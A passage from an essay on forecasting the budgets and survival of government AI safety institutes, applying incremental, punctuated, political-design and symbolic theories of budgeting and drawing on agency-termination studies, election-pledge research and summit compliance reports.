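The forecasters give almost the same probability for a rise above 25%, so ten years of ordinary budgets would hardly help anyone choose between them. Under the bell curve, a rise of 155% is ten standard deviations above the average and has a probability of less than one in 10²². Under the power function, the probability is 0.10 × (155/25)^(−1.5) = 0.0065, or 0.65% a year.

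A third forecaster might prefer an exponential tail, one of the curves that Fatke could not rule out. If we set it to match the power function at both 25% and 50%, we would expect a rise of 155% once in 2,200 years, about 14 times less often than under the power function. Two forecasters who both reject the bell curve could therefore read the same budget history and still disagree this much about the jump that matters most to the centre.

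If 30 AI bodies around the world each had a 0.65% chance of such a jump every year, independently of the others, one would happen somewhere about every five years. A report that some country has more than doubled its AI institute's budget is then unsurprising, and it barely changes the forecast for any other institute.

The invented tail may also understate the chance of large increases for small bodies. It gives a 1.25% chance that a budget will at least double in a given year, whereas 9.8% of the subaccount changes in Anderson and Harbridge's data were doublings or cuts to zero. That figure combines the two, so doublings alone could be much rarer, but they would have to make up less than one in seven of the combined total to match the invented tail.

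### Small budgets swing more

The American data behind the theory cover about 60 large spending categories. *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) follows the standard practice of leaving out changes from a base of less than $100 million in 2009 prices. A centre with a budget of $11 million would not appear in such data, and neither would most of the world's AI safety institutes.

Cavalieri offers better evidence on size, having measured the European spending changes twice, once for ten broad categories and once for 69 narrower ones with less money in each. Both sets of figures are adjusted for inflation:

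| Position in the distribution | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| One change in 20 is lower than | −12.9% | −24.2% |
| One in four is lower than | −1.8% | −3.5% |
| Middle change | +2.1% | +1.9% |
| One in four is higher than | +6.5% | +8.4% |
| One in 20 is higher than | +22.1% | +42.6% |

The median change is almost the same in both columns, but the extremes are nearly twice as large for the narrow categories. Those categories also have a fat tail, since a bell curve with the same middle half would put their last figure at about 17%, not 42.6%.

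Even narrow European spending categories are much larger than an AI institute's budget, which probably changes by larger percentages. An extra $5 million contract would raise an $11 million budget by 45%, and the host agency's leaders could fund it from a larger account without any public outcry. So the theory may be right about how often small budgets jump but wrong about the cause, since many jumps could come from one manager's decision rather than from pressure that built up over years. A forecaster who follows only the headlines would miss the jumps that managers make this way.

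### A frequency without a date or a direction

Knowing that a body has a 1% chance of doubling each year is useful for planning, but its supporters would rather know when it will double. The theory's founders never claimed to predict that, and in 2002 Jones and colleagues described punctuations as "dramatic and unpredictable". The theory would still be more useful if we could tell from visible events, such as crises and elections, when the odds had risen.

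Crises don't reliably cause large budget changes, and they can push spending in either direction. Cavalieri found that the euro crisis of 2009–2013 deepened cuts and held back increases of every size. The pandemic's only clear effect was to soften the very largest cuts. Some of the pandemic money may have gone through laws outside the budget or arrived over several years, so the figures could understate the pandemic's effect. None of the political or institutional factors in the study explained large cuts well.

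A single shock can also produce different results in neighbouring places. In *The other side of chaos*, Workman and Thomas (2025) studied local budgets in one American state after federal COVID-19 money arrived. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, in their introduction to this and 13 other studies of crises, report that the state's poorer counties were more likely to expand their spending dramatically. They also warn that crises raise expectations of transformation but often yield "constrained, fragmented, or performative outcomes". Alarm over the AI incidents of 2026 could therefore bring speeches and new mandates without much money.

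Elections are no better as a signal. In Cavalieri's data, a change in the government's ideological make-up had no significant effect at any point in the distribution. Sedmihradská and Bakoš (2025), in *Budget Punctuations in Czech Local Government*, also found no significant effect from elections or changes of leadership. In Britain, John and Jennings found that only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities set out in the Queen's speech came in the first year of a new government. Baumgartner and colleagues cite this as evidence that continuing governments make most of the big changes. They did make most of them, but they also had far more years in which to do so. If first years made up less than 22% of the period, a large shift was still more likely in a new government's first year than in other years.

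### Whether the money stays

A jump matters less for follow-through if the next budget reverses it. Critics have long complained that the theory's standard method loses this information because researchers pool all the yearly changes and ignore their order. Cashore and Howlett, for example, studied forestry in the American Pacific Northwest, where small steps in the same direction eventually transformed logging practices without a large change in any single year.

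Segal and Baumgartner compare two American programmes. Spending on housing assistance rose from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, grew from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, or about 7% a year. Only the housing increase looks like a punctuation, but Medicare's steady growth added far more money.

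They answered the critics by examining yearly changes in chronological order. Using American budgets from 1947 to 2014, they defined a trend as four or more years of movement in the same direction, ignoring a one-year reversal if the following year made up for it. Almost 65% of yearly changes belonged to a trend. Many such trends would arise by chance. If rises and falls were coin flips, 31% of changes would fall in unbroken runs of that length, and ignoring one-year reversals would raise the share further. More important for the theory, changes inside trends were just as fat-tailed as the others. Growth was also highly concentrated, with 21% of the growing trends producing 80% of the increase.

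This evidence suggests that the incremental and punctuated views describe different parts of the same record. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) reached a similar position in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, after studying total US spending from 1791 to 2010. They found that spending grew by a steady percentage for long periods, as the incremental rules predict, and that only wars and economic collapses shifted it to a new level, from which growth resumed. Smaller events caused single-year jumps or temporary changes in growth.

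Segal and Baumgartner summarise two older results that are more useful for a single body. Robinson and co-authors found that jumps come in clusters, so a body that has just had one is more likely than usual to have another. Flink and Robinson followed more than 1,000 Texas school districts over nearly 20 years and found that many jumps were immediately followed by an adjustment in the opposite direction. A forecaster should therefore widen the range after a jump instead of treating the new figure as a secure base.

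A jump in a budget may also never show up in spending. Sedmihradská and Bakoš compared the budgets that Czech local councils approved, the budgets as amended during the year, and the final spending. They found more punctuations in the allocations than in actual spending. Likewise, if an AI institute's budget is doubled halfway through the year, its spending may rise by much less.

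## The political view that supporters and legal design decide

Under the incremental and punctuated views, forecasters predict a budget from the record of other budgets. Under the political view, they should first ask who would fight for a government body and how hard its legal form makes it to close. Two institutes with the same budget may have quite different prospects if one was created by a law that a powerful industry wanted and the other by a minister's decision that few people noticed.

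### How opponents help design an agency

In an influential 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, the political scientist Terry Moe's main claim was that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter). Moe traced the design of agencies to the interest groups that lobby for and against them. A group that has won a new agency knows that its opponents may hold power after the next election. So it asks for a detailed law that leaves later politicians little room to change the agency's task, for career professionals who will resist interference, and for few political appointees. These protections also make the agency more rigid, and the group would not choose them if it expected to stay in power.

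Opponents also help design the agency, because the winners usually have to compromise. Opponents want an agency that works badly and that politicians can control. They press for political appointments, for the right to appeal and delay decisions, and for rules that make the agency justify itself with "objective" assessments of the consequences. The president then adds another layer of control. Labour unions burdened the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, one of Moe's examples, with awkward provisions meant to force it to act, while business secured a fragmented structure.

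In a hypothetical AI case, companies that can't stop a law creating a testing body might accept it on three conditions: sharing their models is voluntary, they can contest a report before publication, and the body must estimate the cost of every recommendation. Together, these conditions would leave the body with little to show the appropriations subcommittee, even though each sounds reasonable, and that lack of results would become an argument against funding it. Moe thought that choices made when an agency is created usually last far longer than later ones. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot from the founding document, including which concessions the opponents won.

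De Figueiredo (2002) objects in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* that Moe ignores how much political uncertainty varies. He models politics as an endlessly repeated game between two sides. If they expect to alternate in office, each can leave the other's agencies alone, hoping for the same treatment, and neither has to burden its own agencies with protections. This cooperation is more likely in two-party parliamentary systems when power changes hands often. An AI institute with weak legal protection may therefore be safe if the opposition also wants to keep it.

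### How often governments close agencies

Protective design is only worth having if it lasts, and scholars long assumed that agencies almost never closed. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) and found that about 15% of the US agencies that existed in 1923 had closed by 1973, or roughly one closure a year for every 300 agencies. But Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's method missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also covered only agencies inside the executive departments.

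Lewis instead used the official directory, the *United States Government Manual*, to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, the government had ended 251 of these 426 agencies, or 59% (the article prints 62%). On average, a little under 4% ended each year, about twelve times Kaufman's rate.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The work of an ended agency usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Transportation Department. A new name alone did not count as an ending, although *Organizational Demography* treats even a name change as a significant act of political control.

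Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's hazard rate, the probability that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president at the agency's creation. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders were then less likely to control either. Agencies that Congress created by law had about half the rate of those created by executive action. The rate increased most, more than tripling, when control of both the presidency and Congress passed from one party to the other.

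Agencies targeted by the same hostile majority can fare differently. After the 1994 election, the new Republican majority in Congress set out to end three science agencies in the Interior Department. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Survey, the third target, dates from 1879 and survived.

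Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that federal programmes were commonly restructured and commonly closed in later years, and that their appropriations changed significantly. They argue that a Congress is most likely to transform, end or cut the programmes it inherits when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. Cavalieri found no such effect of political change on European spending, but the data covered whole spending categories, which can hide shifts between programmes.

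### Protection from presidents

Insulation means the legal features that limit a president's control over an agency. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examined five of them: creation by law, exemption from the president's power to reorganise the government, exemption from normal review by the White House budget office, fixed terms for the agency's heads, and limits on how many of them may come from one party. Congress can also place an agency outside the departments. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he complained that transport policy had become fragmented as a result.

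Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because Congress likes what they do. The views of the median member of Congress change slowly, while a new president can reverse policy at once. An agency that presidents can't steer therefore stays closer to what Congress wants, and closing an agency usually requires both Congress and the president to agree. Lewis had to assume that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, because no valid measure of policy exists across agencies.

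The 2004 study used nearly the same agencies and modelled the logarithm of an agency's lifespan, T:

ln T = 2.26 + the effects of its features + 1.39·z

Here z is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the features add to the logarithm of lifespan, each one multiplies the typical lifespan. For example, creation by law has an effect of 0.49, which multiplies the typical lifespan by e^0.49, or about 1.6. The table converts the main effects this way and adds Lewis's survival estimates, which hold the other features at their averages.

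| Feature | Typical lifespan multiplied by | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by law | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 4.1 | about 60%, against 20% without it |
| Heads with fixed terms | 1.5 | about 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on members from one party | 3.2 | more than twice as high |
| Regulatory powers | 2.6 | about 48%, against 25% |
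| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | about a third as high |

The estimate for fixed terms is weak because its standard error is more than three-quarters as large as the effect. Exemption from reorganisation had the largest effect, but only one agency with that exemption ended. Presidents also lost the reorganisation power after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983.

A board whose members the president can appoint and dismiss freely is hardly more independent than a single director, and Lewis notes that many official reports have criticised boards as slow and inefficient. Agencies with a board whose members have fixed terms and come from both parties last nearly two and a half times as long as agencies with none of these features. With fixed terms alone, the lifespan is about a quarter shorter. Supporters of an AI institute may therefore gain nothing from a board alone.

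### The dangerous years

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises and later falls. They argued that politicians learn how good an agency is mainly from rare events, such as scandals and accidents. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, politicians wait until they have seen enough. An older theory held that the risk is highest just after an agency's creation and falls every year as the agency gathers allies.

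Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 395 of the agencies and found that the risk of closure rose and then fell, as predicted. The odds of closure were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, and about two and a half times as high as in the ninth. The timing of the peak is uncertain, because the odds were as high in the second year as in the fifth, and smoother versions of the model put the peak somewhere between five and twelve years. The British institute and its US counterpart are about three years old, so both are now at an age when the risk of closure is high.

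The later fall in risk may partly reflect a sorting effect. Suppose half of all new agencies face a 10% risk of closure every year and the other half face 1%. The average risk falls from 5.5% in the first year to 3.5% in the eleventh because most of the high-risk agencies have closed by then, even though no individual agency has become safer. In that case, surviving ten years would be good news for an institute mainly because it suggests that its risk was low from the start.

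Carpenter and Lewis also found that governments closed fewer agencies when deficits were large. They attribute this to the short-run cost of closing an agency. The government has to pay staff to leave and move the remaining duties elsewhere, and it may have to buy off the agency's defenders. Budget pressure alone is therefore a poor reason to predict that an AI institute will close, although it may be a good reason to predict a smaller budget.

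### Where an AI safety institute stands

The typical AI safety institute has almost none of the protective features. A minister or department created it by executive decision. According to *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002), American presidents often act alone when they can't persuade Congress to build the agency they want, so an agency created this way may start without majority support in the legislature. The institute sits inside a department, where it is easy to merge with another office, and its budget goes through the normal review. It has no regulatory powers and tests models that companies share voluntarily.

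By a rough estimate from Lewis's equation, an agency with none of the features typically lasts about 9.6 years and has a 49% chance of reaching ten. Creation by law raises that chance to 63%, and a head with a fixed term raises it to 74%. The differences between these figures are more useful than the figures themselves, because the data end in 1997 and leave out research institutions and offices too small for the directory. Many AI institutes would be left out for both reasons.

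The institute also serves people who are not organised. Almost everyone benefits a little if testers catch a dangerous model early, but few people notice a disaster that didn't happen, while the companies under test know exactly what a bad result would cost them. Lewis's account of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics shows the risk to a technical body in this position. The bureau angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation consistently opposed it. When Eisenhower's administration took office, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its work to two other services.

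AI institutes have some powerful supporters. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo with figures from mid-2025, reports that the US centre had earned strong credibility with industry and government. Members of both parties had introduced bills to give it a basis in law, and a House committee on China saw a role for it in preparing for national-security risks from Chinese AI. Government testers can use secret data that companies can't get, such as nuclear weapons designs, which gives security officials a reason to want the tests and companies a reason to take part.

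This support may be narrower than it looks. On Moe's account, companies could welcome a centre that tests their models by agreement and still oppose any power to compel them. Security officials could get the same tests from their own agencies if the centre closed. Support from both groups might therefore keep the centre's work going somewhere, but not keep the centre open.

### A proposal for a stronger centre

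The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes expanding the US centre into CAISI+, which would test advanced models, give the president emergency assessments and fund research on controlling AI systems. Setting it up would cost $155–275 million, and running it would cost $67–155 million a year, compared with $10 million a year for the existing centre at the time. CAISI+ would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff under special hiring rules and build a computing facility secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services.

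Congress would authorise the centre for five years at first, with its own line in the budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three years. The long-term aim is a permanent authorisation for the core work.

The proposal clearly offers only one of the five kinds of insulation that Lewis examined, which is creation by law. The centre would stay in the Commerce Department, and the memo suggests no board, fixed terms or exemption from budget review. The proposal would bring the centre closer to the president, because the law would make its director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the authority to call emergency meetings of senior national-security officials. A president who valued this advice would strongly defend the centre's budget, but the next president might want a different adviser.

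A five-year authorisation also carries a risk, because the centre would come up for renewal in Congress at about the age when agencies are most likely to close. But the deadline might help if it made supporters organise, and Congress could keep funding the centre after the authorisation expired.

The secure computing facility might protect the centre better than the centre's legal status would. If Carpenter and Lewis are right that the cost of closure deters politicians, a specialised building with trained staff and long contracts would be harder to abandon than an office that borrows its computers. But Congress would have to pay for the facility first. The memo's suggestions for the early months are to move money from other programmes, which would not create a budget base, or to pass a supplementary appropriation.

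### Does the design do the protecting?

The survival studies don't establish whether insulation helps agencies survive. Strong supporters can both win a protective law and defend the agency later, so the law may reflect their strength and add little protection of its own.

A made-up example shows how misleading the figures could be. Of 100 agencies, 50 have strong supporters and an 80% chance of survival, and 50 have weak supporters and a 40% chance. Having a law doesn't change the chance of survival in either group, but 40 of the strongly supported agencies have one, compared with only 10 of the others. As a result, 72% of agencies with a law survive, compared with 48% of those without one. This gap of 24 percentage points is about as large as the one Lewis found over fifty years.

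Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of work an agency did and for divided government at its creation. The estimates held up, as they did in versions that controlled for the size of the majority and how long it had been in power. But Lewis acknowledges that the ideal measure would be the strength of an agency's organised supporters, which the data don't include. The published estimates of insulation's effects are therefore probably too large.

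Cases in which the law stayed in place while support faded would be a better test. The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board were both independent commissions, and both were abolished. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they show that even strong legal protection can fail. The effect of elections on agency survival also suggests this, since a new majority can repeal the law that protects an agency.

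A forecaster can expect a body with its own law to last longer, whether the law itself helps or mostly reflects political support. Campaigners deciding whether to spend two years on a bill need to know which is true. If the law mostly reflects support, they might do better to recruit allies who would still defend the institute after an election.

Survival is also only part of follow-through. Lewis's studies count closures, so an agency that spends twenty years on a frozen budget is a success in their data. A larger first budget made no clear difference to how long agencies lasted, which suggests that a small institute can survive without growing. The US centre in mid-2025 is a plausible example. It had credibility and supporters in both parties, yet the Federation of American Scientists called its funding precarious and put its budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. Supporters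 who would protest an institute's closure may not push for a larger budget, particularly if the money would come from a programme they prefer.

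## The symbolic view that the announcement is often the whole result

A minister who announces an AI institute gets headlines the same day, but hiring its testers and defending its budget take years and attract little notice. On the symbolic view, this difference explains much of the gap between what governments promise and what they fund. Politicians may sincerely want the institute to do well and still have little reason to fight for its third budget, because few voters will check.

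### Credit, reassurance and boredom

The political scientist David Mayhew described the politician's side of this in the 1974 book *Congress: The Electoral Connection*. Mayhew assumed that members of Congress mainly want to be re-elected. To that end, they advertise their names, take positions that voters like and claim credit, which means persuading voters that they personally made the government do something desirable. A member can believably claim credit for a new laboratory in the home district, but hardly for making AI safer across the country. On a national question, the member gains mostly by taking a popular position, and a speech or a vote is enough for that.

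The outside projects that members of Congress added to NIST's fiscal 2026 budget fit this account. A president or prime minister can claim credit for a national institute more convincingly than a member of Congress can, but the credit comes mostly from founding it. The next leader may gain more by launching something new than by funding a predecessor's idea.

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman asked why people who would benefit from business regulation so often stop pressing for it. Edelman studied "quiescence", the visible absence of demands, and rejected the usual explanation of apathy because nobody can observe a state of mind. Most people have no organisation behind them and follow such issues only through the news. When they hear that the government has passed a law or opened an agency, they worry less, even if the problem continues.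 Edelman called this symbolic reassurance. The regulated companies, which are few and well organised, keep bargaining over exemptions, budgets and enforcement, and they get most of the tangible benefits.

The economist Anthony Downs added a timetable. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed about a problem, but the public has hardly noticed it.
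2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups that benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually in the second stage.
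5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it wasn't exciting in itself. AI risk seems to meet the first two conditions but not the third, because AI keeps producing dramatic news. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that the release of the AI model Mythos shocked all the G7 leaders by exposing weaknesses in their cyber-defences. Public interest in AI may therefore revive more often than interest in Downs's examples did, but each revival could still produce another announcement instead of more money for the existing body.

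### The path of a body announced at a summit

If Downs is right, a body announced at a summit gets its first budget while attention is high, and then the budget stops growing. Edelman's account suggests that the body will survive, because closing it would revive public anxiety, but will have few powers that companies object to. On Mayhew's account, politicians will prefer launching new projects to enlarging the body.

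In the incremental equations, a $10 million body's budget grew to about $13.8 million in five years. On the symbolic view, it would still be $10 million. With 3% annual inflation, that would buy what $8.6 million bought at the start. A forecaster should choose in advance when to compare the budgets, because otherwise a defender of the symbolic view can explain away any growth by saying that attention hasn't faded yet.

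American AI policy offers some support for the symbolic view. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the 103 recommendations in a plan that the White House published in July 2025. By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven, had partly implemented 54 and was working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. "Completed" meant only that an agency had produced a public administrative output. The record was strongest for recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and weaker for those that needed appropriations, construction or the agreement of others. The Commerce Department, for instance, had received 78 applications for a programme to export American AI but had not publicly named any winners.

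Sincere officials might produce the same record, because they would probably also do the quick things first. Some of the 33 recommendations may involve secret work, and a year is too short to build a power line. If a second audit finds that most of the 54 partly implemented recommendations are still at that stage in 2028, slowness will be a less convincing explanation.

Observers can also easily call something symbolic too early. Econlib's *a must read* (2010) applied Edelman's term to Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau went on to hire more than 1,500 people and take large banks to court. Governments can also combine symbols with spending, so a solemn speech is not evidence that the money won't follow. *Symbolic Policy*, a book about European responses to COVID-19 in 2020 and the French response to the terrorist attacks of 2015,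 describes how leaders use symbols to claim legitimacy and create a sense of solidarity. European governments also spent enormous sums on the pandemic.

### What remains when attention moves on

Downs was less pessimistic than the five stages suggest. He thought that bodies created at the height of public interest "almost always persist", and that problems that had been through the cycle got more attention afterwards than before. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was founded for the War on Poverty of the 1960s and still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed the replacement in 1981.

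*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's ideas on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and mid-1982. Each change created an organisation, abolished one or replaced one with another that did similar work. In almost every policy area, the changes had a clear peak decade. Of the 12 areas that could be compared with opinion polls, seven peaked in the same decade as public concern and four peaked in the decade after.

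Activity fell after the peak but not to its old level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Much of the later activity was replacement. In agriculture, where the government had created many bodies in the 1930s, replacements made up 82% of the changes in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood thought that governments make mistakes when they create many organisations quickly, and have to correct them later. The new names of the British and American AI institutes may therefore be a normal result of hurried founding rather than a sign that either government has lost interest.

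Peters and Hogwood's study, like Lewis's counts of closures, can't show whether funding stopped growing. They avoided using budgets because budgets often change for reasons unrelated to political interest.

### Governments keep more promises than voters expect

The main evidence against the symbolic view comes from research on election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries. Parties that entered government kept a clear majority of their pledges at least partly. In the United States, the president's party kept over 60% on average.

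The researchers searched party manifestos for commitments specific enough to check, which ruled out statements such as "we support fair treatment for all". They then looked for evidence in laws, ministerial decrees and budget figures. According to a 2016 manuscript of the study, based on slightly fewer pledges, seven researchers separately scored the same 40 pledges using the same evidence, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on average. Deciding what counted as a pledge was harder, and average agreement in a test of nine researchers was 74%.

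In the manuscript, Thomson and colleagues report that governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59%. The rate was 86% in Britain, where one party held a parliamentary majority at the start of all five governments in the data. After controlling for economic growth, time in office and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of keeping a pledge (the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of breaking it) were 66% lower for a majority coalition than for a single party with a majority. For example, if a single party kept 80% of its pledges, an otherwise similar coalition would keep about 58%.

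A parliamentary majority mattered much less, since single-party governments without one did at least as well. Sweden's single-party minority governments kept 87% of their pledges, compared with 68% for its majority coalition. A forecaster who knows only that a government has promised an AI institute should therefore be more optimistic if one party governs alone.

These results contradict the cynical claim that most promises are only for show. Thomson and colleagues also report that people can often tell whether a government has kept a specific promise, which is a problem for Edelman's view. But voters probably find it easier to check a tax cut than the staffing of a laboratory.

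### Why the rates don't carry over to AI institutes

Some election pledges are easy to keep because they promise no change. Governing parties kept 89% of these, but there were only 755 of them, so excluding them lowers the overall rate from 59% to 56%. A larger problem is that governments would have done some of the promised things anyway. In Germany, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges came true at least in part. A kept promise is therefore weak evidence that making it changed what the government did.

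Parties also make promises they don't expect to keep. Thomson and colleagues mention that Republican platforms regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which would have required unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. They note that such pledges show commitment to key supporters, as Mayhew would expect.

A party's opponents can quote its manifesto at the next election, but few voters hear what their government promised at a summit. If governments keep promises partly to avoid embarrassment, they should keep summit promises less often than manifesto promises.

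The published scores for summit promises are nevertheless high. According to Kirton, G7 members have a compliance rate of 74% with their summit commitments on AI and quantum technology, and averaged 91% for the AI, quantum and digital commitments of 2025. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts a record 70 such commitments at the 2025 summit. Leaders who make more promises and keep more of them may be taking the subject more seriously, or they may be choosing easier promises.

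The scoring rules make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) assessed a promise by the G20, a wider group of large economies, to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions about governing it. Members scored +1 for doing both, 0 for promoting only cooperation, and −1 for doing neither. All 20 scored +1.

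Any other score would have been difficult to get, because a verbal affirmation could count as action and the action did not have to be new. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI held 11 days after the leaders' declaration, so the organisers had presumably planned it before the declaration. It also included a United Nations resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, so nearly every other G20 member could claim the same credit.

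The percentages also look stricter than they are. The G7 and G20 researchers convert a score of +1 to 100%, 0 to 50% and −1 to 0%. A rate of 74% could therefore mean that members fully kept just under half of their promises and partly kept the rest.

### One promise scored in different ways

Suppose two governments each promise at a summit to "establish a national AI safety institute". In its press release, each government mentions £60 million over three years and 60 posts. Three years later, country A's institute has a web page and three staff, and has received £6 million. Country B's institute has 48 staff and has received £51 million. Both sums are in announcement-year prices.

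| Test | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Summit scoring: did the government act? | +1 (100%) | +1 (100%) |
| Election-pledge scoring: does the institute exist? | Kept | Kept |
| Money ratio | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Staff ratio | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The first two tests can't distinguish the institutes, even though one could test advanced AI models and the other could barely answer its email. Adding the £60 million to the wording of the promise might not help much, because a researcher would then probably score both promises as partly kept, and the headline rates for election pledges count partly kept pledges together with fully kept ones.

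An institute has to exist before it can receive its money, so the share of promises that pass the strict test can't be higher than the share that pass the loose one. To use invented figures, if 80% of announced institutes open and 40% of those get most of their money, only 32% of the announcements pass the strict test. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of opening and the chance of funding separately.

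### Tracking the promises from the AI summits

Governments have held four main AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* notes that governments set up the first national AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and that these grew into a network of ten members. This is strong evidence that summits produce more than words, but membership of a network is another test that a very small institute can pass.

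The available counts of kept promises cover companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish policies for managing severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each company against every component of the promise. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU (2025), the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

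The rate is higher on a looser test, which is whether a company has published a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI model evaluation group METR, lists 12 companies that had done so by December 2025. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, so the rate was 12 out of 20, or 60%, compared with 38% on the Midas Project's test ten months earlier. Some of the difference is due to the extra time, but the list includes Meta and xAI, which the Midas Project had named as falling short.

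Companies can also weaken a policy after they have earned credit for publishing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. Scoring companies only in the week of the deadline would leave out these later changes, just as counting newly opened institutes would leave out later budget cuts.

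No comparable count seems to exist for governments' promises at the AI summits, and the summits are poorly equipped to produce one. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host sets. A new host has little reason to use its own summit to check on what other governments promised at the last one. Many of the New Delhi initiatives are also too new to judge. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes them as voluntary and in the early stages of implementation.

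Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 member organisations, may fill the gap. In *Building Momentum*, published after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track commitments from all four summits. In July 2026, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub for this and other work, opening to the public in spring 2027. It will ask organisations to document their own actions on the hub, and a separate annual report will assess the record. Unless that report covers budgets and filled posts, country A's institute could do as well in it as country B's.

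## Does a law secure the money? Older agencies and pending AI bills

Passing a law takes far more political effort than making a summit promise, so a law ought to be a better sign that money will follow. The political view supports this, since Lewis found that agencies created by law usually lasted longer. On the incremental view, a law that provides no money doesn't change a body's base, so next year's budget will be close to this year's with or without the law. The two views lead to different forecasts for a body that has a law but no money, and for one that has money but no current law. There are American agencies of both kinds.

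### Seven years without a budget

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to investigate explosions and leaks at chemical plants and recommend ways to prevent them. The law gave the board strong protection. It forbids any other agency or executive official to direct the board's work, according to the board's website. The board must also send its budget request to Congress and the White House budget office at the same time, so legislators can see the original figure before the White House changes it. This is a weaker form of the exemption from budget review that was associated with much longer agency lifespans in Lewis's data.

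Even so, the board did not open until January 1998. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency $1 million to set up the board, but neither President George H. W. Bush nor President Clinton gave the board the support it needed, and other agencies investigated chemical accidents instead. In 1995 an explosion in New Jersey killed five workers, and the official investigation stalled. Unions, community groups, the state's governor and Senator Frank Lautenberg then pressed for the board, and Congress included $4 million for it in a spending bill for fiscal 1998. Clinton signed the bill in early November 1997, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997).

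In *Chemical Safety Board*, a statement to the Senate from Congress's auditors, Wood (1999) blamed the delay on "funding constraints". But $4 million was a tiny sum in the federal budget. More likely, nobody with enough influence had been willing to push for it. The 1990 law may still have helped after the explosion, because campaigners could ask Congress to fund a board that already existed in law, without first having to persuade it to create one.

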